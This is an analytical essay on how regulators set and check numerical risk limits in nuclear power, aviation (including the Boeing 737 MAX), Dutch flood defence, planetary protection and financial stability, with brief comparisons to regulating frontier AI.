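| Equipment and procedures | Specific requirements | The NRC, through rules and licences | Binding |

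The policy statement "was not a regulation", as an NRC paper put it, and in 1990 the commissioners said that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. An owner whose reactor has a calculated core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 per year therefore breaks no law, though NRC guidance expects any changes the owner proposes to reduce that figure or leave it unchanged. The owner would break the law by running the reactor with a broken diesel generator for longer than the licence allows.

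The numbers still affect what the NRC can demand. It can order an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection only if it shows that the improvement would add substantially to safety and that the gain justifies the cost. Its staff judge the gain partly by the expected fall in core damage frequency, so a low estimate can spare an owner an expensive upgrade. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this American use of risk limits to help choose safety measures as an exception, since other industries more often compare a risk estimate directly with a limit. It reports that in Britain, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

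The 1986 statement also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define a large release. The staff spent several years trying to write a usable definition. They found that, at that frequency, any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop.

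### Comparing the models with the accidents

The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had three accidents in which a large part of a core melted: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after the same tsunami, so the count is either three accidents or five melted cores. If every reactor had exactly met the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number would have been two. At the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, it would have been one.

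| Fukushima counted as | Total | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% | 8% |
| Three events | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% | 0.4% |

The last two columns assume that events are independent, which is wrong for the three Fukushima reactors. Five is the right count for estimating the risk to a single reactor, because five reactors melted. But those five provide only about three independent pieces of evidence, so the lower row overstates the evidence against the models. Counts that include partial melting in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, give higher rates.

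People who distrust the models take this record as a sign that the models leave things out, and their case is fairly good. A tree contains only the failures that someone thought of, and floods, earthquakes and operator confusion are harder to include than pump failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, compared the calculations for two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which share a design and an owner. In the first results, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio was two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in practice than predicted.

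Defenders of the models reply that the world record mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor had an unstable design and no Western-style containment building, and no American plant resembled it. Owners also changed equipment and training after each accident, so the average over 50 years may overstate the risk today. Both points are reasonable, but the second is hard to test. Excluding past accidents because their causes have been fixed will always make the remaining risk look small, and the next accident may have a cause that nobody has fixed.

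The American record alone doesn't settle the question either. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the benchmark rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 39 per cent, so the accident is only weak evidence against the benchmark. They have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt, but by the rule of three that excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,500 reactor-years. The present American fleet would have to run for more than 300 years without a melt to confirm the benchmark this way.

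The accident record therefore rules out a core damage frequency of 1 in 500 per reactor-year, which would have produced about 40 core melts worldwide. But a regulator can't use the record to tell whether its reactors meet the benchmark, because the benchmark falls between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000, and the record can't distinguish those two frequencies.

### Learning from near misses

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence destroyed the core at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was running at nearly full power.

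The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, looks for events like the one at Davis-Besse. A precursor is an event that included some but not all of the steps to core damage. NRC analysts take the plant's risk model, enter the failures that happened as certain, and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed, which is called the conditional core damage probability.

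Suppose the outside power supply fails in the invented plant above. Because that step has already happened, its 1 in 50 chance drops out of the calculation, and the conditional probability of core damage is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000. If one diesel had already broken down, only the other would have to fail, and the conditional probability would rise to about 1 in 970. When equipment breaks but no accident starts, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A diesel that was out of order for 90 days at this plant would raise that chance by about 5 in a million.

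According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an equipment fault counts as a precursor at 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress, and its budget request lists preventing those of high safety significance as a performance goal. This makes them a proxy target that politicians can see. The NRC's annual report on abnormal occurrences for fiscal year 2025 listed none at a commercial nuclear plant (NRC, 2026).

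The threshold for an event that begins an accident sequence, such as a power failure, differs from plant to plant and can be higher than 1 in a million. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. Analysts put the conditional probability at 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas 1 that July did count, although its probability was lower, at 4 in a million. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers both events.

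Plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024. After a first screening, analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors. NRC inspectors found a tenth precursor that no owner had filed an event report about. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter found no significant upward trend and concluded that owners' risk management and NRC oversight remained effective.

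The number of precursors does not support so strong a conclusion. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total calculated risk, so a year with few precursors can carry more risk than a year with many. The numbers are also so small that a real change in risk could go unnoticed for years. The reports are more useful for finding particular weaknesses that inspectors can address. For example, emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, equalling the highest three-year total on record.

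The programme also isn't a fully independent check on the risk models, because it uses such models to estimate the probability of the steps that didn't happen. If the steam-driven pump in the example failed one time in 25 instead of one in 20, the conditional probability with a broken diesel would fall to about 1 in 1,200, and the event would no longer count as significant. If the model omits a route to core damage, the result leaves out that route's probability, even if the plant came close to it.

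### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The commissioners had not changed the 1986 statement by August 2025, when the NRC published its history of the safety goals. But the rules around it have been changing quickly. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations and guidance (NRC, 2026).

The most relevant change is Part 53, an optional route for licensing reactors that the NRC completed in 2026, which makes risk calculation central to the application. Mondaq's *What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and the levels they aim to meet, subject to NRC approval. In August the NRC published draft guidance on what its staff would find acceptable, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). Letting applicants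 propose measures is sensible engineering, since core damage means little for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But it also gives companies a part in choosing the standard they are judged by, several steps removed from anything Congress voted on.

A broader rewrite of licensing and safety oversight was still a proposal on 1 September 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release that the rewrite would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The commissioners have also revised the criteria inspectors use to decide whether to document a problem (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings. Serious problems would probably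 be documented under any reasonable criteria, but anyone comparing precursor counts before and after 2026 will have to allow for the change.

### How the goals do on the four tests

The NRC's goals show that a government can put an acceptable risk of disaster into numbers, so they pass the test of statement in a limited way. But unelected commissioners, not Congress, chose the numbers, after their own advisers had told them the choice was largely political. The commissioners also chose to cover deaths but not contaminated land. After the Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, the commission considered a separate policy on property damage and decided against it.

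Performance against the goals is hard to measure. Nobody can observe the health risk, and the core damage frequency comes from a model that the plant's owner usually builds. The NRC's own models are a safeguard, but they use similar methods and much of the same data.

Nuclear regulation is strongest at correcting problems. Regulators get warning from precursors to accidents, inspectors can order repairs within days, and a country can still investigate and change its rules after a core melt.

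It is hard to tell from a core melt alone whether a reactor had missed the benchmark, because 94 reactors all exactly at the benchmark would still have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one melt in a decade. But investigators can usually find out whether an owner skipped a test or ignored a warning. So in practice the NRC can hold owners to account for the diesels and the procedures, and it uses the probability to help decide which ones to require.

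An AI regulator would start with much less evidence than a nuclear regulator has. Nuclear engineers work with known designs, and after testing a valve thousands of times they can expect the next one of the same type to behave similarly. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical method assumes analysts can broadly identify beforehand how a system may fail. That assumption fits language models in open-ended use poorly, and researchers are still adapting the method. A new frontier model may also replace the old one within months, before anyone has gathered the equivalent of even a few hundred reactor-years of experience. Some AI disasters would leave no second chance, which has not been true of any core melt so far.

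Nuclear power and AI also differ in how much of the risk comes from deliberate harm. When the NRC's commissioners published the trial version of their goals in 1983, they left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because they saw no basis for measuring those risks. A nuclear regulator can leave out deliberate harm and still cover most of its concerns, but an AI regulator that did so would have to exclude terrorist attacks with engineered viruses.

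## Aviation, flood defence and planetary protection

The world has had too few core melts to check the nuclear models properly, but airliners fly so many hours that engineers can compare their predictions with a long record. This makes aviation the best case for regulating to a very small probability. Dutch flood law contains a probability that elected politicians voted for, which American nuclear regulation lacks. Space agencies have had the hardest job, because they have had no past cases to learn from in trying to limit the chance of contaminating Mars, or of contaminating Earth with something from Mars.

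### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators expect any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is the effect that one or more faults have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all engine power. It is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. Milder conditions have looser limits, which *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists alongside those of other industries.

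| Failure condition | Typical effect | Must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

The strictest limit comes from accident statistics of the 1970s, when airliners had roughly four accidents per million flight hours. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the reasoning was that about a tenth of these accidents involved aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours, and that a sensible objective would be less than one per 10 million. A large aircraft was then assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, a round number, so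 each was allowed a hundredth of that rate. If an airliner had 1,000 such conditions, each could meet its limit and the aircraft would still crash ten times as often as intended.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so manufacturers show compliance by analysing the design. They list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and classify the result by severity. For the most severe failures, they build fault trees like those for reactors. The required reliability comes mainly from redundancy. For example, three independent components that each fail once in 10,000 hours will all fail in the same hour only about once in a trillion hours.

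The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't rely on multiplication alone. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), it told engineers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the aircraft could still land safely. Engineers can't measure a failure rate for software mistakes on a test bench, so manufacturers follow a development process that gets stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

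The current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), says that any showing of compliance is based on "engineering and operational judgment". In a few places it doesn't use probability at all. For example, passengers may have to evacuate for so many different reasons that the FAA couldn't define suitable scenarios for calculating the risk, so it accepts specific design features or reliability tests for escape slides and emergency lighting instead.

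### Why the number seems to work

Downer, who studies how governments regulate technology, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that tests and models could never justify a figure like one in a billion. Every test, Downer points out, depends on a judgement about whether it is enough like real flight. To test whether an engine can survive hitting birds, for example, engineers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but they still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. Birds also fly in flocks, so one flock may well stop both engines.

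Redundancy has the same weakness. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and all four engines stopped, though the crew restarted them and landed. If each engine failed independently once in 100,000 hours, all four would fail in the same hour about once in 10<sup>20</sup> hours, nearly a million times the age of the universe. Downer (2009) concludes in *When Failure is an Option* that such calculations predict the effects of redundancy imperfectly.

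Yet airliners do seem to be about as reliable as calculated. Downer argues that this is because regulators mostly judge a new airliner by how earlier designs performed. They satisfy themselves that the changes are harmless and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well. He calls the process "actuarial more than it is predictive".

This works only because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from their crashes. Airliners have rounded windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, after cracks started at the corners of their rectangular windows. Manufacturers also put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after air forces had used them for decades.

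Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, which broke with almost every convention of airliner design. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a far worse rate than ordinary jets. The comparison is suggestive but rests on a single accident. An aircraft type with a true rate of one crash per million flights would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

The strongest argument for the one-in-a-billion standard is that flying became much safer. Downer accepts this, writing in The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the rate of accidents from technical failure implies that critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. But pilot training, air traffic control and warning systems improved over the same decades, so the fall in accidents is better evidence for the whole system of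 regulation than for the numerical standard.

The record can also confirm the overall objective much more easily than the limit for any single failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours in ten years. If no system failure causes a crash in that time, the rule of three supports the overall objective of one such crash per 10 million hours. Confirming a rate of one per billion hours for a single failure condition would take the same fleet 1,000 years.

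### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Its engines were larger and further forward than on earlier versions, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. A major failure need only be rarer than one in 100,000 flight hours, and Boeing judged that a single sensor was enough to meet that limit.

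In October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crew, who were also handling several other alarms, lost control. All 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause.

Boeing's mistake was in the severity class, which rested on a guess about human behaviour and determined which limit applied. This could have happened even if every probability estimate was correct. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it couldn't have relied on one sensor at all.

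The 737 MAX is also a problem for Downer's account. It was the sort of cautious update that should have inherited its predecessors' safety, but decades of experience with older 737s provided no evidence about whether MCAS was safe. Past service is a reliable guide to a new model's safety only if someone correctly judges which changes are small.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors. In 2020 Congress passed a law that led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond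 to them.

### Flood probabilities in Dutch law

About 60 per cent of the Netherlands would flood regularly without its dikes, dunes and dams, and nine million people live in that area. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government developed standards for the water level that each defence had to withstand. Along the coast this was a level that occurs on average once in 4,000 to 10,000 years, and along the upper rivers once in 1,250. But a dike can also fail at lower water levels, for instance when water seeps underneath and carries sand away. Since 2017 the law has therefore set a limit for each section of dike on the yearly probability of a flood from any cause.

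The explanatory memorandum to the bill, Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2016), shows how the government derived the limits. It began with a basic level of protection, under which nobody living behind a main flood defence should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. If 1 per cent of the people in an area would die in a flood, after allowing for those who leave in time, the flood may happen no more than once in 1,000 years:

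1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

A cost-benefit analysis then estimated the level of protection that would minimise the combined cost of the dikes and the expected damage, including a value for lives lost. Suppose a flood would do €10 billion of damage. Cutting its yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 avoids an average of €9 million of damage a year, so the stronger dike is worth building if its extra cost per year is less than that. The government set stricter limits where this calculation supported them, or where a flood might kill many people at once or disable vital infrastructure.

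Politicians made the central choice of how much risk to accept. In 2012 a motion in the lower house asked the government to work from a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the same figure appears in the opening lines of the bill (Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten (nieuwe normering primaire waterkeringen)*). The lower house passed the bill unanimously in July 2016 (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten*, 2016), and the senate approved it that November without debate or a vote (Eerste Kamer, *Hamerstukken*, 2016). Parliament left the rules for calculating a dike's strength to the minister.

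### Checking the dikes

Engineers know more about water levels than about the strength of the dikes. Gauges record high water every year, so engineers can see how much higher the rarer levels are and extend the pattern to levels rarer still. If the once-in-100-years level is 60 centimetres above the once-in-ten-years level, they might expect the once-in-10,000-years level to be 1.2 metres above the once-in-100-years level. The pattern may not hold that far, and climate change is shifting it, but every winter adds data on the more common levels. Moderately high water also shows inspectors where the dikes are weak, because water seeps through at those spots.

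The regional water boards and the national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, must assess their defences at least every 12 years. An inspectorate checks that they followed the rules, and the minister sends the results to parliament. The first round under the new limits covered 237 sections totalling about 3,500 kilometres. Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023) reported that 62 per cent of the sections fell short of the legal standard, including 26 per cent that fell far short.

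This is less serious than it sounds, because the limits allow for the population, economy and climate that the government expects in 2050, and the dikes have until then to comply. One weak spot can also make a whole section non-compliant. Even so, the managers estimated that nearly 2,000 kilometres needed work. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2023) told parliament that this would cost roughly €24 billion, about twice what the government and water boards had agreed to contribute, and that the 2050 goal was at risk. Members of parliament can therefore see the shortfall and debate who should pay for it decades before the deadline.

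The inspectorate reported only broad categories because the software could not yet produce precise flood probabilities. Some of the figures behind the categories were plainly wrong. Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* (2024) examined ten sections with calculated flood probabilities above 1 in 10 a year. No main flood defence in the Netherlands had failed for decades, and thirty years without a failure is enough to rule out probabilities that high.

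The network, a group of Dutch flood experts, found that managers usually started with cautious assumptions and stopped refining them once a better estimate wouldn't change the category. That was reasonable if the estimate was only used to decide which dikes to strengthen first. But many of the experts wanted a realistic measure of risk, and the profession had never settled which purpose the estimate served. According to the analysis, calculated probabilities elsewhere may be too low, which is much harder to discover.

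### The same limit, a weaker dike

A dispute on the Wadden Islands, off the north coast, shows how much the calculation matters even when parliament has fixed the goal. In January 2026 Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026) announced plans to relax the limits for several islands after a 12-year review. The permitted annual flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 on Schiermonnikoog, and from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 for one section on Terschelling.

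The islanders' maximum risk of death stays at 1 in 100,000, but the experts have changed their view of how a flood would unfold and how many people would get away beforehand. Assuming that 65 per cent of people leave in time, rather than nobody, lowers the calculated risk to an average islander by 65 per cent.

Local politicians objected. In June the minister replied, in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken normering primaire keringen* (2026), that the technical standard was not up for discussion because experts were responsible for calculating it. The new estimates may well be better than the old ones, and money saved on the islands can strengthen dikes where a flood would kill more people. But the government can now change the limits for individual sections by decree, and a new method can loosen them tenfold while parliament's own number stays the same. Parliament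 does hear about such changes in advance, and the minister promised to take no irreversible step before a committee had debated the plans.

### Keeping Earth's microbes off Mars

Planetary protection means preventing spacecraft from carrying life from one world to another. A microbe from Earth that grew on Mars could ruin the search for Martian life. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination but sets no numerical limit. Earlier in the 1960s, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, had adopted a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating Mars during the whole period of biological exploration. To apply it, planners had to guess how many spacecraft would go and give each a share of the allowed risk.

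They calculated the risk from a single mission with a formula based on work by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. A common version is

P<sub>c</sub> = N × R × P<sub>S</sub> × P<sub>I</sub> × P<sub>R</sub> × P<sub>G</sub>

where N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft at the start, R the fraction that survive sterilisation and the journey, and P<sub>S</sub> the chance that a microbe survives conditions at the planet. P<sub>I</sub> is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, P<sub>R</sub> the chance that a microbe gets out of it, and P<sub>G</sub> the chance that the microbe then grows.

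Technicians could estimate N from samples, and engineers could estimate P<sub>I</sub>. But nobody could measure P<sub>G</sub> by experiment, because it depended on Martian conditions that no one understood well. In 1978 an American expert committee put P<sub>G</sub> below 1 in 10 billion for surface soil outside the polar regions and below 1 in 10 million for the polar caps, far lower than the values planners had used in the 1960s.

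Suppose three live microbes get into the soil. If P<sub>G</sub> is 1 in 1,000, the chance of contamination is about 1 in 330, and this one mission breaks the limit for the whole programme. If P<sub>G</sub> is 1 in 10 billion, the chance is about 1 in 3 billion, and the agency could have skipped the sterilisation.

COSPAR dropped the formula for most missions in 1984 and began setting requirements by destination and type of mission. Under the rules that followed, a Mars lander that isn't looking for life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Spores are dormant bacteria that survive heat and drought. Technicians wipe parts of the spacecraft, heat the samples to kill less hardy microbes, and count the colonies that grow over the next few days.

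The spore limit is easy to state and check. It is roughly how clean NASA's two Viking landers were before NASA sterilised them with heat for their 1975 launch. It therefore reflects what engineers had achieved, and nobody can say what probability of contaminating Mars it corresponds to. The count also misses microbes that don't form spores or won't grow in a laboratory dish. COSPAR kept a probability limit for missions to Jupiter's icy moon Europa, which must have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the moon's ocean.

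### Bringing samples back

A mission that brings rocks back from Mars might release a Martian organism on Earth. The chance of harm depends on whether Mars has life and what that life would do here, and nobody has a sound way to estimate either. Planners therefore set a limit only on the chance of release.

In 2012 an expert group advising the European Space Agency recommended keeping the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.01 micrometres or more below 1 in a million. A 0.01-micrometre particle is smaller than nearly all viruses. Engineers working on a joint mission with NASA adopted the figure as a design goal.

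Engineers can work towards a release limit by drawing a fault tree for a leaking seal, a meteoroid strike or a hard landing, and then changing the design. The planned capsule, for instance, had no parachute and had to survive hitting the ground at full speed, so a parachute failure couldn't break it open. Engineers can test seals and drop capsules, but they still have to estimate how likely the rarer failures are, and there is no earlier Mars capsule to check those estimates against.

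### Who chose the numbers

| Regime | Who chose the probability | Who chose the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Regulators and engineers | Regulators wrote the design rules; manufacturers classify failures and propose designs, which regulators approve |
| Dutch dikes | Parliament, using limits that experts had calculated for each section | The ministry and its experts, who write the assessment rules |
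| Mars landers | Scientists in COSPAR | Scientists in COSPAR, who replaced the probability with a spore count |
| Mars sample return | Expert advisers; space agencies adopted their figure | Space agencies and their engineers, who choose the seals and tests |

All of these limits pass the test of whether they can be stated, at least as numbers. The Dutch limit does best because politicians chose the risk of death and voted on the limits that followed from it. The aviation limit is just as precise, but a manufacturer can escape it by misclassifying a failure.

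Risk is easiest to measure in aviation because anyone can count crashes, though the count covers the aircraft as a whole and not each failure condition. Dutch inspectors can examine every dike but can't yet reliably estimate the flood probability for each one. For Mars, outsiders can check the spore count but can't check either probability.

Aviation also corrects mistakes fastest, because regulators can ground an aircraft within days, though they grounded the MAX only after a second crash. Strengthening a dike takes years, but the country can recover from a flood.

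It's also easier to tell whether a dike failed because it was inadequate or because the flood was extreme than the small probabilities suggest, because gauges record the water level. If a dike fails at a level that comes every ten years, its manager can hardly blame the weather, but a level that comes once in 50,000 years is a fair excuse. Crash investigators can often do something similar by tracing an accident to a particular decision, such as relying on one sensor. With a Mars capsule, a particle that small might leak unnoticed, and if it carried something that could multiply on Earth, there might be no way to get it back.

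## Financial stability: delegating an objective that cannot be measured

Many central banks that target inflation are also responsible for preventing financial crises. This is probably the closest existing match to an AI regulator's job, since a crisis is a rare disaster that the public wants to keep unlikely. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, Parliament gave the Bank of England a duty to "protect and enhance" financial stability and modelled the formal arrangements on those for monetary policy, as Kroszner explained in *The crucial role of financial stability in a central bank’s policy strategy* (2025). The Bank has a Financial Policy Committee as well as a Monetary Policy Committee, and the Chancellor sends each of them a remit.

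When inflation reached 3.3 per cent in March 2026, the Governor had to write to the Chancellor, who replied in a public letter (HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026)). Financial stability has no figure that could trigger such a letter. That summer the Financial Policy Committee reported that weaknesses in share prices, government debt and risky lending remained, and that some had become "more pronounced" since December (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026)). Readers could tell that the committee was worried, but not how likely it thought a crisis was or what probability it would consider too high.

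### Success when nothing happens

In the April 2026 speech that explained the time-consistency problem, Bailey, the Bank's Governor, said that no single number could capture financial stability. It has too many dimensions, and it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends and instability begins. Success comes "when nothing happens". He therefore called delegating financial stability "a less robust contract" than delegating monetary policy.

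The tools also make the contract weaker. A central bank changes one interest rate, which affects nearly everyone. To keep the financial system stable, it needs dozens of rules, and each one costs particular firms money. Bailey pointed out that any one of these rules may look dispensable even though the whole set is essential. A bank can therefore argue, usually correctly, that dropping the one rule it dislikes won't cause a crisis.

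The lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes. Bailey likes to quote the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote that people naturally come to believe in a new era once a crisis is far enough behind them, and after one such speech a listener politely suggested that he stop quoting Minsky.

Carolyn Wilkins (2026), an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, compared the monetary policy and financial stability mandates in slides for a conference at Stanford University in May. Monetary policy works slowly, but inflation figures arrive often enough for officials to explain a missed target as it happens. With financial stability, losses can surface years after the decisions that caused them, which tempts supervisors to go easy on a troubled bank. Success in maintaining financial stability is also "often counterfactual", meaning it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

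Bailey concludes that independence in this field needs a firmer basis. One could equally conclude that ministers should keep more of the job themselves, since nobody can properly check whether the experts are doing it well. He suggests putting monetary policy and financial stability policy under one objective, the value of money. The first would protect what a pound can buy, and the second would make sure that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, a reply by the economist Biagio Bossone, welcomes the idea and proposes building more theory on it. The shared objective may well help the Bank explain itself, but it doesn't supply a measure, because a pound in a bank that is going to fail is still worth a pound until customers can't withdraw it.

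### Why trial and error works for inflation

*The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes* (Tucker, 2016) explains the difficulty more precisely by comparing financial stability policy with setting interest rates. A central bank doesn't know the right rate in advance, so it picks one and watches what happens. If firms run short of capacity and wages and prices rise faster, the rate was too low, and the bank raises it. A financial stability committee can't work this way because it doesn't know which figures would show that it had made a mistake.

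A regulator may not even know whether its own tools will make credit easier or harder to get. Suppose regulators tell banks to hold more capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors do. If this surprises investors, they may conclude that the regulators have seen something frightening, and credit will become harder to get. If investors were already worried, they may be relieved that regulators have acted, and credit may become easier to get.

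Firms also have reasons to hide the risks they take. Tucker compares the safety of the financial system to common grazing land. While the system looks safe, lenders charge each bank little for risk, so a bank gains by secretly taking slightly more. If every bank does this, they use up the safety they all rely on.

Rules help, but some of the risk moves to where the rules don't reach. If regulators cap how much a bank may borrow for each pound of shareholders' money, the bank can buy the riskiest assets that people still think are safe. American banks did something like this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they lent heavily to the governments of developing countries. Other firms do the same business as banks but aren't legally banks. Regulators can also be tempted to quietly let their country's banks take more risk than it agreed internationally, because the country gets the extra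 lending now and may share the damage with its neighbours later.

By 2007, in Tucker's account, the system's resilience was "wafer thin". Trouble in the fairly small American market for subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records) was enough to start the crisis. The quiet years before it were weak evidence of safety, and they also encouraged the risk-taking that ended them. AI companies could likewise take more risks if a few years without a disaster made expensive safeguards look unnecessary.

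### A standard of resilience

Tucker's alternative is to require the system to withstand a shock of stated severity, instead of trying to observe how likely it is to fail. This is a resilience standard. To decide how severe the shock should be, somebody needs three inputs:

1. society's tolerance for crisis;
2. a model of the system, covering how losses spread between firms and how easily others could take over the work of those that fail;
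3. a view of the process that generates shocks, meaning how often the first losses arrive and how large they are.

Tucker argues that elected politicians must choose or approve the tolerance, while the model and the view of shocks are matters for scientific inquiry. Most economists think low inflation does not reduce a country's long-run growth, so letting central bankers define price stability themselves does little harm. Nobody knows whether the same is true of financial safety. A ban on risky borrowing might make crises very rare but also make the country poorer, so elected politicians should decide how much prosperity to give up for fewer crises.

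A country can set different tolerances for different kinds of crisis, since some, as Tucker points out, are much worse than others. It might insist that payments never stop but accept a few months in which loans are hard to get. The financial system can also withstand a shock in several ways. Banks may survive it, or new firms may replace the ones that fail. The authorities may also use resolution, which means taking over a failing bank, making its investors bear the losses and keeping its services running.

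Politicians have approved standards of this kind. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed new international rules on bank capital at a summit in Seoul in 2010, and European legislators later put them into law. But Tucker observes that all three inputs had mostly stayed implicit in such rules. The leaders approved capital requirements without anyone telling them plainly how many crises those requirements would allow.

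### One failure in a thousand years

One part of the capital rules does state a tolerance as a probability. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main economies, published a framework that lets large banks calculate their required capital with a formula. The formula is set to a confidence level of 99.9 per cent over one year, which means that a bank's losses are expected to exceed its capital once in a thousand years on average, according to the Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005).

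The bank estimates how many of its borrowers default in an ordinary year. The formula then calculates how many would default in a year so bad for the economy that only one year in a thousand is worse. The result depends on how closely borrowers' finances follow the economy, a correlation that the committee sets.

Suppose a bank has lent £100 million to large companies for one year. It expects 1 per cent of the loans to default and to lose 45 per cent of the money on each default. The expected loss is £450,000, which the bank treats as a cost of doing business. For these loans the formula uses a correlation of about 0.19 and puts defaults in the terrible year at 14 per cent, for a loss of £6.3 million. The bank must hold capital for the difference, about £5.9 million.

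Suppose the bank estimates the ordinary default rate at 0.5 per cent when it is actually 1 per cent. Its capital requirement falls to £4.2 million, and the real chance that losses exceed that capital rises to about 1 in 250 a year. If the bank's estimate is right but the true correlation is 0.30, the chance is about 1 in 210. The rule's stated confidence level is still 99.9 per cent in both cases.

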